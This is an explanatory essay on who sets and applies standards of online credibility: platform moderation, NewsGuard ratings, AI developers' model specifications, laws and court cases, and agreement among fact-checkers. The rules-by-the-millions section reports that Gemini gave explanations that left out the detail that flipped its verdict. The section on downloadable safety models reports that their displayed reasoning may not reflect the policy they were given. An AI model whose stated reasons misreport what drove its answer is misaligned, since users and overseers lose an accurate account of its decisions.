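Rules are predictable and, at least in principle, treat like cases alike. But they also catch the wrong people, such as a driver doing 51 on an empty road where the limit is 50, and miss others, such as a driver doing 49 in thick fog. People who want to misbehave can do as much as the rule allows. Standards adapt better to unforeseen cases, but they take more work to apply and leave more room for the enforcer's prejudices.

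A platform with thousands of reviewers has reason to prefer rules, since reviewers in different countries need to reach the same answer. But if John McDowell was right that a checklist of neutral features can't fully capture an evaluative concept, longer policies will reduce surprises without eliminating them.

### Rules by the millions

Early filters strictly followed a rule to block listed words. They removed a slur even when members of the insulted group were reclaiming it, and missed it when somebody misspelled it. Language models use context and can recognise coded insults that aren't on any list.

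Keydar and colleagues argue that this gives the platform a different kind of law, which they call "rules by the millions". In training, a model picks up a huge number of small patterns about words, speakers and situations. Each pattern works a little like a rule, and the model combines them with different weights to produce a verdict. From outside, the result resembles a judge applying a standard, but nobody wrote the patterns or can list them.

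They illustrate it with a small test of Google's Gemini. They gave the model a one-sentence definition of hate speech and the antisemitic trope that nearly every major American television channel is Jewish-owned. Gemini classified the bare statement as hate speech. When they added "According to NYT" to the beginning, Gemini classified it as not hate speech. When they replaced "NYT" with "Steve Bannon", the name of a former adviser to Donald Trump, Gemini again classified it as hate speech.

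Gemini's explanation for the *New York Times* version was that the sentence makes a claim about ownership without expressing hatred. That description fits the bare statement equally well, and it doesn't mention the newspaper, the only thing that had changed. The test is good evidence that a model's stated reasons can leave out what changed its answer.

The test is weaker evidence for the paper's other conclusion, that the model responds reliably to relevant context and ignores irrelevant detail, because three versions of one sentence are too few to establish that. It is also debatable whether Gemini was right to change its verdict, since anyone can type a newspaper's name in front of a slander. And because the definition was so short, the test mostly shows how a model fills the gaps in a vague policy. A policy that included Meta's written exception for reporting other people's speech might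 have produced different answers.

Human reviewers also rely on habits they can't fully explain, and in one respect software is easier to examine. A researcher can change one word and run the model again, as Keydar and colleagues did, whereas a reviewer will remember the first version. But a model's quirks affect every post it processes, not just one reviewer's queue. "Rules" may also be too strong a word for these patterns, because users can't cite them in an appeal and policy teams can't repeal them.

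The practical danger is a gap between the published policies and how posts are moderated. Meta made its policies more and more precise during the same years that it moved towards software that exercises discretion, and in May 2025 it announced that it was testing language models trained on those policies. Training a model to follow the text very literally would narrow the gap, but Keydar and colleagues think it would also destroy the sensitivity to context that made language models attractive.

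### Who controls a platform's policy

Meta can change its policies at any time. It consults academics and campaigners and receives recommendations from the Oversight Board, but it need not follow the Board's advice on wording. The policies are public, and since 2018 they have included much of the detail that Facebook previously shared only with its reviewers. Some parts remain internal, as the exception for news reports was when the Pakistani outlet posted its video.

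How the software applies the text is much harder to see. In one of the Board's earliest cases, Facebook argued that the Board should consider only the outcome, not whether a machine or a person had removed the post. That position makes little sense if the software is filling gaps in the policy, because correct outcomes could still hide a bad unwritten rule. People at Meta still decide the policy, which cases reach reviewers, and some appeals.

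### NewsGuard's score out of 100

NewsGuard judges whole sites by nine criteria. On each one, a site either passes and earns all the points or fails and earns none.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
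| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers and gives contact or biographical details | 5 |

NewsGuard rates a site with 100 points "High Credibility", one with 75 to 99 "Generally Credible", and one with 60 to 74 "Credible with Exceptions". It calls a site below 60 unreliable and advises caution, or "maximum caution" below 40. NewsGuard used to show readers a green mark for 60 or more and a red one for anything lower, but its *Note to Users* announced that the number would replace the colours.

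The number is more informative than a colour, but sites with very different failings can get the same score. A site that fails the first two criteria loses 40 points and scores 60. So does a site that publishes nothing false but fails on corrections, opinion, headlines and writers' names. In practice the first site would probably fail on corrections too, which would lower its score to 47.5. Most readers would want to know which kind of site they were looking at, but only the written report that accompanies each score explains the difference.

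NewsGuard's criteria mix rules with standards that require judgement. To pass the corrections criterion, a site generally needs to have published at least one correction a year. An analyst can check this quickly, but a small, careful site that made no mistakes could fail. The most heavily weighted criterion depends on whether a site's falsehoods reach a level that, in NewsGuard's judgement, signifies "a clear disregard for factual accuracy", and two honest analysts could disagree about that. NewsGuard admits that the criteria are unfair in one case, where professional outlets lose five points for withholding their writers' names to protect them from reprisals.

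Only NewsGuard can change the criteria or their weights. It calls the criteria apolitical, which is plausible for one such as whether a site labels its advertisements. The weights still reflect a view of what good journalism is.

Anyone can read NewsGuard's criteria, so publishers know how to improve their scores. The company says more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts. But adding a list of owners is easier than reporting more accurately, so a higher score doesn't always mean more reliable news.

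Applying NewsGuard's written criteria still takes a good deal of human judgement. A trained journalist assesses each site and asks the publisher to comment on any criterion the site seems likely to fail. At least one senior editor and both chief executives then review the report, which can include the publisher's reply. NewsGuard has been in dispute with the US government over its work, but it does name the people responsible for its verdicts.

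### What AI developers write for their own models

AI developers write standards for what their models tell people. These standards affect what people find credible because many users now ask a chatbot whether something they have read is true.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a long document of this kind for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution*. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) accept that clear rules are predictable and make violations easier to spot, but they generally prefer to cultivate judgement. One reason is that Claude may generalise from a narrow rule. If Anthropic taught it always to recommend professional help, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might learn to put protecting itself first. The document does include seven absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to build weapons of mass destruction, but none concerns ordinary questions of credibility.

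On those questions Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to match the evidence, even when this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. On political subjects it wants Claude to use neutral terms, give balanced information, and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. That last condition is the hardest to apply. Claude should present several perspectives on whether abortion is wrong, but not on whether to replace blood pressure tablets with juice without asking a doctor. Many questions fall between these, and during a conversation Claude itself decides whether a consensus exists.

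Businesses that build products on Claude can switch off its default of giving balanced views, for instance in an app for debating practice, but they must not have it give users false information that could deceive them.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, relies more on explicit rules and worked examples. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. A user can ask for a one-sided essay and get one, but the model shouldn't drift towards the user's opinions merely because of the tone of the conversation. OpenAI also promises never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise objectivity.

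OpenAI argues that it should write so much down because intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs to make. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would make all the decisions, and people outside the company would have nothing specific to dispute. Anthropic has a different concern, which is what a model learns from narrow rules, so both companies could be right.

Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, approve of Anthropic's choice. They argue that a model will apply any text as a standard, so a text written as a standard gives a more honest picture of what will happen. They also acknowledge that standards give power to whoever applies them, in this case the company's own product. Their argument seems sound for a chatbot's conversation with a willing user. OpenAI's argument has more force when a verdict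 affects someone else, such as a publisher whose article the model calls unreliable, because that person needs specific wording to point to.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are both public, and anyone may copy Anthropic's without permission. Mor and colleagues point out that Anthropic also has more specific guidelines, about which the constitution includes little detail. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from several departments approves the final version. Anthropic expects to revise its constitution, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it doesn't specify who must approve amendments. At both companies, people decide on the text and test whether the model follows it, but they don't decide individual answers.

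### Models that read somebody else's policy

A developer can also leave the standard to its customers. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download and run. The user supplies a written policy and the content to be judged, and the model returns a verdict and its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is trained on labelled examples without being given the policy itself, so changing the policy means training it again. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a moderator could try all three wordings of the beetroot rule in an afternoon.

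This gives whoever runs the model full control of the policy's text, and a small forum could use it without hiring engineers to train anything. Nothing obliges that person to show the policy to users. OpenAI developed the method by rewarding a model for matching the judgements of human experts, so the experts' way of reading a policy presumably influences how the model applies a new one.

OpenAI tested the models by supplying several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives scores of 46.3% for the larger model and 52.2% for the company's internal tool. Accuracy on each individual policy can be much higher than these scores. A model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would get all ten right on only about 48% of items. OpenAI also found that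 classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still do better, and warned that the displayed reasoning may include language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given.

A model needs the relevant facts as well as a clear policy. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that models matched a fact-checking site's verdicts poorly until they received summaries of its articles. Whoever writes the policy may therefore also have to choose the evidence.

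### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. They could propose principles or vote on existing ones, and they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes (Anthropic, 2023). Most statements attracted broad agreement, although the software also identified two groups with different opinions. Anthropic turned the results into 75 principles that it could use to train a model.

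One of the principles people agreed on is that the model should give the most reliable and truthful answer it can. This would not help anyone decide what to do about the beetroot post, since supporters of all three wordings could accept it. Voting on short statements is a good way to find shared aims, but disagreements tend to appear later, in the definitions and exceptions. In this exercise, Anthropic's staff turned the votes into principles.

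Meta has run community forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in which members of the public read briefing material, discuss it in small groups and question experts before giving their opinions. This suits difficult trade-offs better than a quick vote, and a forum could in principle debate the three wordings. But Meta chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers, so participants can advise on the standard but don't control it.

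### Letting users choose a labeller

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, gives users more direct control. Anyone can set up a labelling service there, define its labels and apply them to posts or accounts. Users subscribe to the services they like and choose whether each label hides a post, adds a warning or does nothing. A group of doctors could label risky health advice under the harm wording, while another service could label only claims that evidence contradicts. The beetroot post would then look different to each service's subscribers.

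A labeling service's operators can change its definitions at any time, and subscribers who dislike the change can leave. Subscribers can read the descriptions of the labels, but the service need not publish the detailed instructions that its reviewers or software follow. Bluesky also keeps some moderation of its own that users of its app can't switch off, and it can take posts down for everyone. Somebody has to judge each post or build the software that does, and a volunteer service may have nobody available when a user wants to dispute a label.

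## When governments set or punish standards of credibility

Governments can override the standards that platforms, rating companies and AI developers set for themselves, and more governments are trying to. By the end of 2025, 151 of the 201 jurisdictions that Abbas and colleagues surveyed had at least one binding law on false or harmful online information. The number of new measures each year, including proposals and non-binding codes, rose from 11 in 2016 to 71 in 2025.

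A state can also influence what counts as credible without passing a law. Officials can press companies in private, buy only AI that meets the government's definition of neutrality, or punish people who rate sources. American administrations have done all three since 2021, and some of the resulting court cases are still open.

### Distrust of private judges and distrust of the state

Critics point out that nobody elected platforms or rating companies. A few firms can hide opinions that no law forbids, and an outlet with a poor rating may lose advertising from companies it has never dealt with. In *Announcement of a Visa Restriction Policy Targeting Foreign Nationals Who Censor Americans* (2025), US Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused foreign officials of "flagrant censorship actions" against American companies and residents over whom they have no authority.

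Others think the state is the most dangerous judge of truth because it often has a stake in the answer. Many of the claims a government would like to call false are about the government itself. It can also fine, jail or deport people, while a platform can at most close their accounts. Reason's *ABC's victory is the latest in a long line of judicial rebukes* (2026) cites a Reuters count in which judges ruled against the second Trump administration in 75 of 93 free speech cases. Many involved retaliation against the president's critics. In November 2026 a judge blocked an early review of the licences of television stations owned by ABC, a network whose coverage the president considers unfair.

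That count covers many kinds of speech, and people tend to sue when they have a good case, so it doesn't measure how often officials abuse their power. But it does show that a government can campaign against censorship and still punish speech. The two complaints are consistent, and the examples below give some support to each.

### Laws that say who decides what is false

Abbas and colleagues sort binding laws by what they do. The shares are percentages of laws, not countries, and they add up to more than 100% because many laws do several things.

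| Approach | What the law does | Share of binding laws |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalties | Fines or jails people who create or knowingly spread prohibited content | about 45% |
| Duties on platforms | Requires risk assessments, reports or procedures for handling complaints | about 35% |
| Official rulings on truth | Lets a named body decide whether a claim is false, usually with power to order a correction or removal | about 25% |
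| Remedies for victims | Helps people harmed by such things as fake intimate images | about 6% |
| Labels of origin | Requires labels on AI-generated content, or checks on who posted it | 4% |

These laws have no common definition of falsehood. A law in Kyrgyzstan penalises "unreliable" information in the media or online, while a Chinese offence covers invented reports of disasters, epidemics and other emergencies when the reports seriously disrupt public order. The laws also differ on what the speaker must have known. Of the 409 measures in the survey, 185 apply to people who share a falsehood knowingly and 69 to people who share one carelessly or by accident. Where a law provides for an official ruling on truth, a minister or agency usually makes the first ruling, which a court may later review.

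Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (2019) is the best-known law of this kind. Any minister may order a correction if a false statement of fact is circulating in Singapore and the minister thinks an order would serve the public interest. The Act covers only what a reasonable person would take as a statement of fact, so it excludes opinions. But it counts a statement as false if any part of it is misleading, even only in context, which gives ministers much more discretion than the word "false" suggests. Whoever posted the statement must usually display a correction notice but can leave the post up. People who object must first ask the minister to reconsider, and can then appeal to the High Court.

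By July 2026 Singapore had issued 146 correction directions in 92 cases. TikTok has recently been removing that many videos about every six seconds. The comparison supports those who worry about private power, but it leaves out how much a minister's order may deter others from criticising the government. Singapore has used the Act repeatedly against a small group of people and organisations, and the figures can't show whether this group keeps publishing falsehoods or ministers single it out. Mill's argument has little force against corrections, but a minister who rules on criticism of the government is unlikely to be impartial.

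Courts elsewhere have rejected similar powers. India authorised an official fact-checking unit to identify false or misleading information about the national government, and the Bombay High Court struck down the provisions in 2024 before the unit started work. Mongolia's Constitutional Court struck down a criminal ban on false information in November 2025. The judges in both cases were concerned about broad or unclear wording and weak safeguards.

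Judges can offer this protection only where they are independent. Abbas and colleagues found that jurisdictions whose laws allow correction orders had a median score of −0.38 on the World Bank's rule-of-law index, compared with 0.05 for other jurisdictions. The index runs from roughly −2.5 to 2.5. The gap was similar for laws that let officials rule on what is true. These powers are therefore somewhat more common where people have less protection against their misuse, though Singapore scores well on the index.

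### Duties on platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess at least once a year whether their services create serious risks, for instance to elections or public health. They must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission supervises them and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The Act doesn't define truth or ban falsehoods as such. It also gives users the right to receive reasons for moderation decisions and to appeal them.

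A separate Code of Conduct on Disinformation commits the companies that sign it to measures such as cutting off advertising revenue for disinformation and working with fact-checkers. Signing is voluntary, and X left in 2023. Since July 2025 the Code has been part of the Act's formal system, so a platform can cite the Code as evidence that it is managing its risks.

In December 2025, almost two years after opening proceedings, the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, ordering X to pay €120 million for deceptive verification practices, an inadequate archive of advertisements and poor access for researchers. The Commission could establish these breaches without deciding whether any post was true. X has challenged the decision.

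Human Rights Watch's *Trump's Selective War on Censorship* (2026) argues that the European rules are "not about censorship at all", because they make platforms responsible for dealing with illegal content. This fairly describes much of the Act, but the duty to reduce risks also extends to lawful posts. The Commission judges whether a platform has done enough, so a company that fears a fine may remove lawful posts.

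An official can also use the Act to pressure a company without opening a case. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the Act, wrote to X's owner, Elon Musk, shortly before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on the platform. Breton reminded Musk of X's duties and warned about the spread of harmful content. The Commission said it had not approved the letter's timing or wording. Nothing in the Act forbids such an interview, but Breton's department could recommend a fine.

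### Pressure behind the scenes

Breton published his letter to Musk. Private pressure is harder to assess, because a platform that removes a post after hearing from an official might have removed it anyway.

That difficulty decided *Murthy v. Missouri*, the main American case on the subject. During the pandemic, White House staff and health officials repeatedly urged platforms to act against posts about COVID-19 and vaccines. Missouri, Louisiana and several people who had lost posts or accounts sued the federal government. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the plaintiffs had no standing, or right to bring the case. The platforms had their own reasons to restrict such posts and had begun doing so before much of the contact took place. The plaintiffs could not trace particular removals to particular officials, or show that they were likely to face the same treatment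 again.

The Court therefore never decided whether the officials had acted unlawfully. The Louisiana Attorney General stresses that the three dissenting justices adopted the phrase "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign". The Court had made the general rule clear a month earlier in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, holding unanimously that officials may try to persuade companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech.

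The case ended on 25 March 2026, when a judge approved a consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement. It bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the federal cybersecurity agency from using threats to make Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube censor protected speech. According to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026), the decree covers only the plaintiffs and lasts ten years, and the Brownstone Institute, a critic of pandemic policy, called its concessions "decorative". The decree doesn't bind the White House, whose staff had sent some of the bluntest messages.

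The decree also doesn't prove that the Biden administration censored anyone. The introduction to *Consent Decree*, from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, quotes President Trump's claim that the previous administration "trampled free speech rights". By then the plaintiffs and the government agreed on this, so neither had a reason to test it at trial. The affair still lends some support to critics of platforms, because users can't tell whether an official influenced a decision that a company made in private.

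Governments may also try to influence tools that platforms share. Companies exchange digital fingerprints of known terrorist and child abuse material so that each can find copies, so one wrongly listed item could disappear from many platforms at once. Global Network Initiative's *Content Moderation, Human Rights Due Diligence, and Government Demands* (2025) warns that definitions of terrorism vary between countries and that fingerprints collected for one purpose may be used for another. But one participant in the discussions behind it thought that not using such tools would probably pose the larger risk to human rights.

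### Ordering platforms to be neutral

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large platforms from suppressing opinions. The Texas law bars them from moderating posts by viewpoint, unless the content is illegal. In *Moody v. NetChoice* in July 2024, the Supreme Court set aside the lower courts' rulings on both laws because neither court had examined everything the laws might cover, such as private messages. The Court did not finally decide whether either law was constitutional. In November 2024 an appeals court returned the Texas case to the trial court for a fuller inquiry.

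In strong guidance to the lower courts, the majority said that a platform makes protected editorial choices when it selects and arranges posts for a feed like Facebook's, and that a state may not override those choices merely to produce what it considers a better balance of views. On this reasoning, Texas may not control Facebook's feed just because Meta is unelected.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether the same protection applies when a company tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts and lets it decide what is hateful. She questioned whether any human being has then made an expressive choice that the Constitution protects. The Court didn't answer. A platform that writes a detailed policy and checks how its software applies it would presumably have a better claim than one that lets the model define the term.

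### Buying neutral AI

A government has more freedom when it buys AI than when it regulates it. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids manipulating answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Under this second principle, developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

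One of the order's examples is an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes and American founders in pictures. People of any politics can recognise that as an error. But the only dogma the order names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", under which it lists concepts including unconscious bias and systemic racism. How much either explains is partly a question for research. By treating them as dogma, the order takes a side in a dispute on which it demands neutrality.

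The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. It relies largely on disclosure. Suppliers must provide documents such as a usage policy and a description of the model, and give users a way to report answers that breach the principles. Agencies can also ask about a model's hidden instructions and tests for political bias.

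This is much less intrusive than a government list of correct answers, and documents like OpenAI's Model Spec already disclose a good deal of what agencies might want to know. But disclosure can't settle whether a particular answer about abortion or policing is neutral, so officials keep considerable discretion in deciding which suppliers have complied. The order covers only what the government buys, but it could also change what everyone else reads if developers don't want to maintain a separate model for federal agencies.

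### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

NewsGuard also sells its ratings to advertising companies, which can use them to keep clients' ads off sites rated unreliable. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. Ferguson now chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, which in May 2025 demanded records of NewsGuard's methods and communications, and the names of the outlets it had rated and of its employees since 2018. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages before it challenged the demand in January 2026 and sued in February.

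The FTC has a serious argument that competing advertising companies might have broken competition law, whatever their motives, if they agreed to withhold money from the same outlets. In March 2026 the FTC refused to withdraw its demand and denied retaliating against NewsGuard for its speech.

The remedies go well beyond collusion, though. The FTC attached a condition to the merger of two large advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic, and later reached settlements with Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The settlements stop each company from directing clients' money according to "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the client explicitly asks, and the FTC describes the merger condition as materially identical. These companies therefore can't adopt such a policy on their own initiative, even if they have agreed nothing with their rivals. The restrictions make it harder to sell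 opinions about which outlets are credible, although the FTC has not itself said which ones are.

NewsGuard's influence would be cause for concern even without collusion. If a few companies place most advertising and all of them buy the same ratings, one firm's nine criteria could determine whether an outlet survives. Encouraging competing raters would address that problem without restricting the use of ratings.

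The FTC dropped its demand for records on 16 April 2026, saying the settlements had made the records unnecessary. Soon afterwards a judge refused to issue a preliminary injunction because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeal judges pressed its lawyer on the same point at the hearing. The judges had not ruled by early December.

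Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, had more success against a separate FTC investigation. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2025), a judge blocked that investigation in August 2025 and an appeals court kept the block in place in October.

### Visa bans on moderation campaigners

In May 2025, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio introduced a policy restricting visas for foreigners the government considers responsible for censoring Americans. By December, the State Department was telling its officers to apply the policy to fact-checkers and content moderators, as OPB's *State Department to deny visas to fact checkers and others, citing 'censorship'* (2025) reports.

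On 23 December the department barred five Europeans from the country. One was Breton, who had left the European Commission the year before. The others were Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. Ahmed, a permanent resident of the United States, sued. Three days after the announcement a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him, according to Reuters' *US judge halts detention of anti-disinformation British campaigner* (2025).

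Bloomberg Government's *US Sanctions Former EU Official, Others in Swipe at Europe* (2025) reports that Rubio justified the bans by saying European ideologues had "led organized efforts to coerce American platforms". "Coerce" fits a commissioner who could threaten fines better than a campaigner. TRT World reports that Washington targeted HateAid's leaders for their role as "trusted flaggers" under the Digital Services Act. That role is Washington's best evidence that a private group can hold some official power, because national regulators approve trusted flaggers and platforms must deal with their reports first, though the platform still decides whether a reported post is illegal.

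In March 2026 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members include academics and journalists, challenged the policy in court. The government replied that the coalition had suffered no injury and that the policy protected Americans from coercion by foreign officials. Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy on 14 July while the case continues. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the coalition, Boasberg accepted that the government may have a legitimate interest in excluding foreign officials who censor Americans' speech in the United States. But the policy also covered researchers and fact-checkers, and it applied only to those who favour moderation, so it probably discriminated by viewpoint. The filings in the institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* show that on 4 November the judge confirmed that the suspension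 includes a paragraph whose status had been disputed.

Boasberg's reasoning might allow a narrower policy that excluded someone like Breton, who wrote to Musk as a public official. It gives much less support for excluding a researcher who argues that platforms should label more posts, because platforms are free to ignore that advice.

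## Whose judgements serve as the right answers

Reference labels come from people who apply a standard to examples. If a company says its system is 95% accurate, it means the system matched these people's labels 95% of the time. A system can therefore score highly by repeating their mistakes.

### How people produce a reference label

Platforms can reuse their paid moderators' decisions as the right answers, as Meta does. Researchers often recruit whoever is easy to reach. The raters for *ToxiREX* (2026), a set of toxic comments in several languages, were mostly university staff and students, many of them undergraduates in artificial intelligence. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared AI labels for anti-immigrant comments on TikTok with those of six people in Germany, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The researchers did not screen them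 by politics, and list this as a limitation because political views may affect how people read such comments.

Raters' judgements also depend on their instructions. Researchers can ask them to apply a detailed policy or to give a personal reaction, and the same person may find a post offensive but think it breaks no rule.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes its choices in unusual detail. The researchers recruited 123 Americans of varied ages and ethnic groups to judge 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The conversations ran up to five turns, and raters answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, such as whether it contained misinformation. The researchers then discarded 19 raters for low-quality work, such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This probably removed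 many careless ratings, but it may also have removed people who sincerely found nothing unsafe, because their answers would have looked much like those of someone who wasn't reading.

That left 104 opinions on every conversation, while most datasets have three to five. The researchers counted a rater as calling a conversation unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any safety question, and they used the majority verdict as the crowd's label. In-house safety experts, who also write guidelines for raters, labelled the same conversations. Their labels differed from the crowd's in 34% of cases, mostly because the experts saw a danger that most raters did not. A classifier that always reproduced the crowd's label would therefore agree with the experts only 66% of the time.

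### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. This can flatter them when one answer is much more common than the other, because they would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict.

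Suppose two people label 100 posts. They agree that 85 are harmless and 5 are harmful, and each calls another 5 harmful that the other calls harmless. They agree on 90% of the posts, and each has called 10% harmful. If they had labelled posts at random at those rates, they would be expected to agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each had called half the posts harmful and they had still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

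Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance, then subtracts the result from 1. It also works with missing answers and with scales such as one to five. For *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023), two researchers independently searched a newspaper's database for 513 statements. They agreed on whether a statement was there in 92.8% of cases, but alpha was only 0.797 because they would have disagreed by chance on only about 35%.

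High agreement shows that raters are consistent, but they may all be making the same mistake. A single agreement figure can also hide differences between groups. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), politically diverse Americans labelled social media comments about COVID-19 vaccination. Of the three tasks, they agreed most when classifying a comment's subject, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.51, yet this was the only task in which party affiliation made a statistically significant difference to their answers.

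### Do fact-checkers agree with each other?

Reference labels for credibility often come from fact-checkers' verdicts, and scholars have argued for more than a decade about whether they should. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) accused fact-checkers of assuming that facts are never open to interpretation. For example, fact-checkers may treat a politician's statement as one fact when it contains several. Uscinski and Butler also objected to rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events had happened.

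Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that this critique drew on organisations that did not check facts regularly or consistently. She also took agreement between fact-checkers as a sign of their accuracy. Uscinski answered in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)* (2015) that shared political bias could explain this agreement just as easily.

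Later studies mostly support Amazeen on how far fact-checkers agree, at least about plain falsehoods. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that they overlapped on only about one statement in ten. They agreed fairly often on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often in the range of "Half True" and "Mostly False". An earlier version of the paper gave an overall kappa of 0.52 (Marginal Revolution, *Checking how fact-checkers check?*, 2017).

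Lee and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, used software to find 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked. The two organisations gave identical ratings to 521 of them, or 69.6%. The researchers then read the other 228 cases to find out what had gone wrong:

| Reason for the different ratings | Cases |
|---|---|
| The two organisations use different rating scales | 98 |
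| They focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes found the claim unproven and PolitiFact reached a verdict | 13 |
| They contradicted each other | 1 |

The single contradiction was over a column that said "anyone" caught in voter fraud should lose their citizenship and be deported. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants, while PolitiFact thought it could include any American.

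That count of one is rather low, because the 59 differences of focus also involve judgement. For example, Snopes and PolitiFact both knew that members of Congress had not received a 21% pay rise, but Snopes rated the claim "False", while PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" because the budgets for members' offices had gone up. Whether office budgets matter here is the sort of question that Uscinski and Butler thought fact-checkers overlooked.

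Markowitz and colleagues compared PolitiFact's and the *Washington Post*'s ratings of Donald Trump's statements during his first term. The two agreed almost completely on whether a statement was false or misleading. That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the *Post*'s database contained only statements it had already judged false or misleading. Their ratings of how bad the statements were had a correlation of only 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match. When PolitiFact gave its worst rating, "Pants on Fire", the *Post* nearly always gave its worst too, but when PolitiFact rated a statement "Half True", the *Post*'s ratings were seemingly random.

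All these organisations also chose which claims to check. Agreement was lower in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), where three professional fact-checkers judged the same 207 articles, which Facebook's algorithms had flagged as worth checking. They could answer "true", "misleading", "false" or "can't tell". All three gave the same answer for 49.3% of articles and three different answers for 8.7% (Fleiss's kappa was 0.38). They also agreed less about political articles than about others. This study is probably the best guide to how much agreement a platform should expect, because a platform can't restrict itself to claims that are easy to settle.

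### Why the middle of the scale is harder

Fact-checkers have to weigh what is accurate in a half-true claim against what is wrong or missing, which they don't have to do with a plainly false one. For example, Trump said he had won awards for environmental protection. The *Post* gave this its worst rating, while PolitiFact called it half true because he had once received an award for donating land in New York State on which he had not managed to build a golf course. Neither organisation had its facts wrong. Lim adds that politicians sometimes choose ambiguous words on purpose.

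Categories also exaggerate small differences. Suppose two fact-checkers privately score claims from 0 to 100 for accuracy and call anything below 40 false. If they score a claim at 5 and 10, they will both call it false, but if they score it at 38 and 43, they will publish different verdicts even though the gap is still five points. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute that trains fact-checkers, called assigning a rating "an editorial, not a scientific, method".

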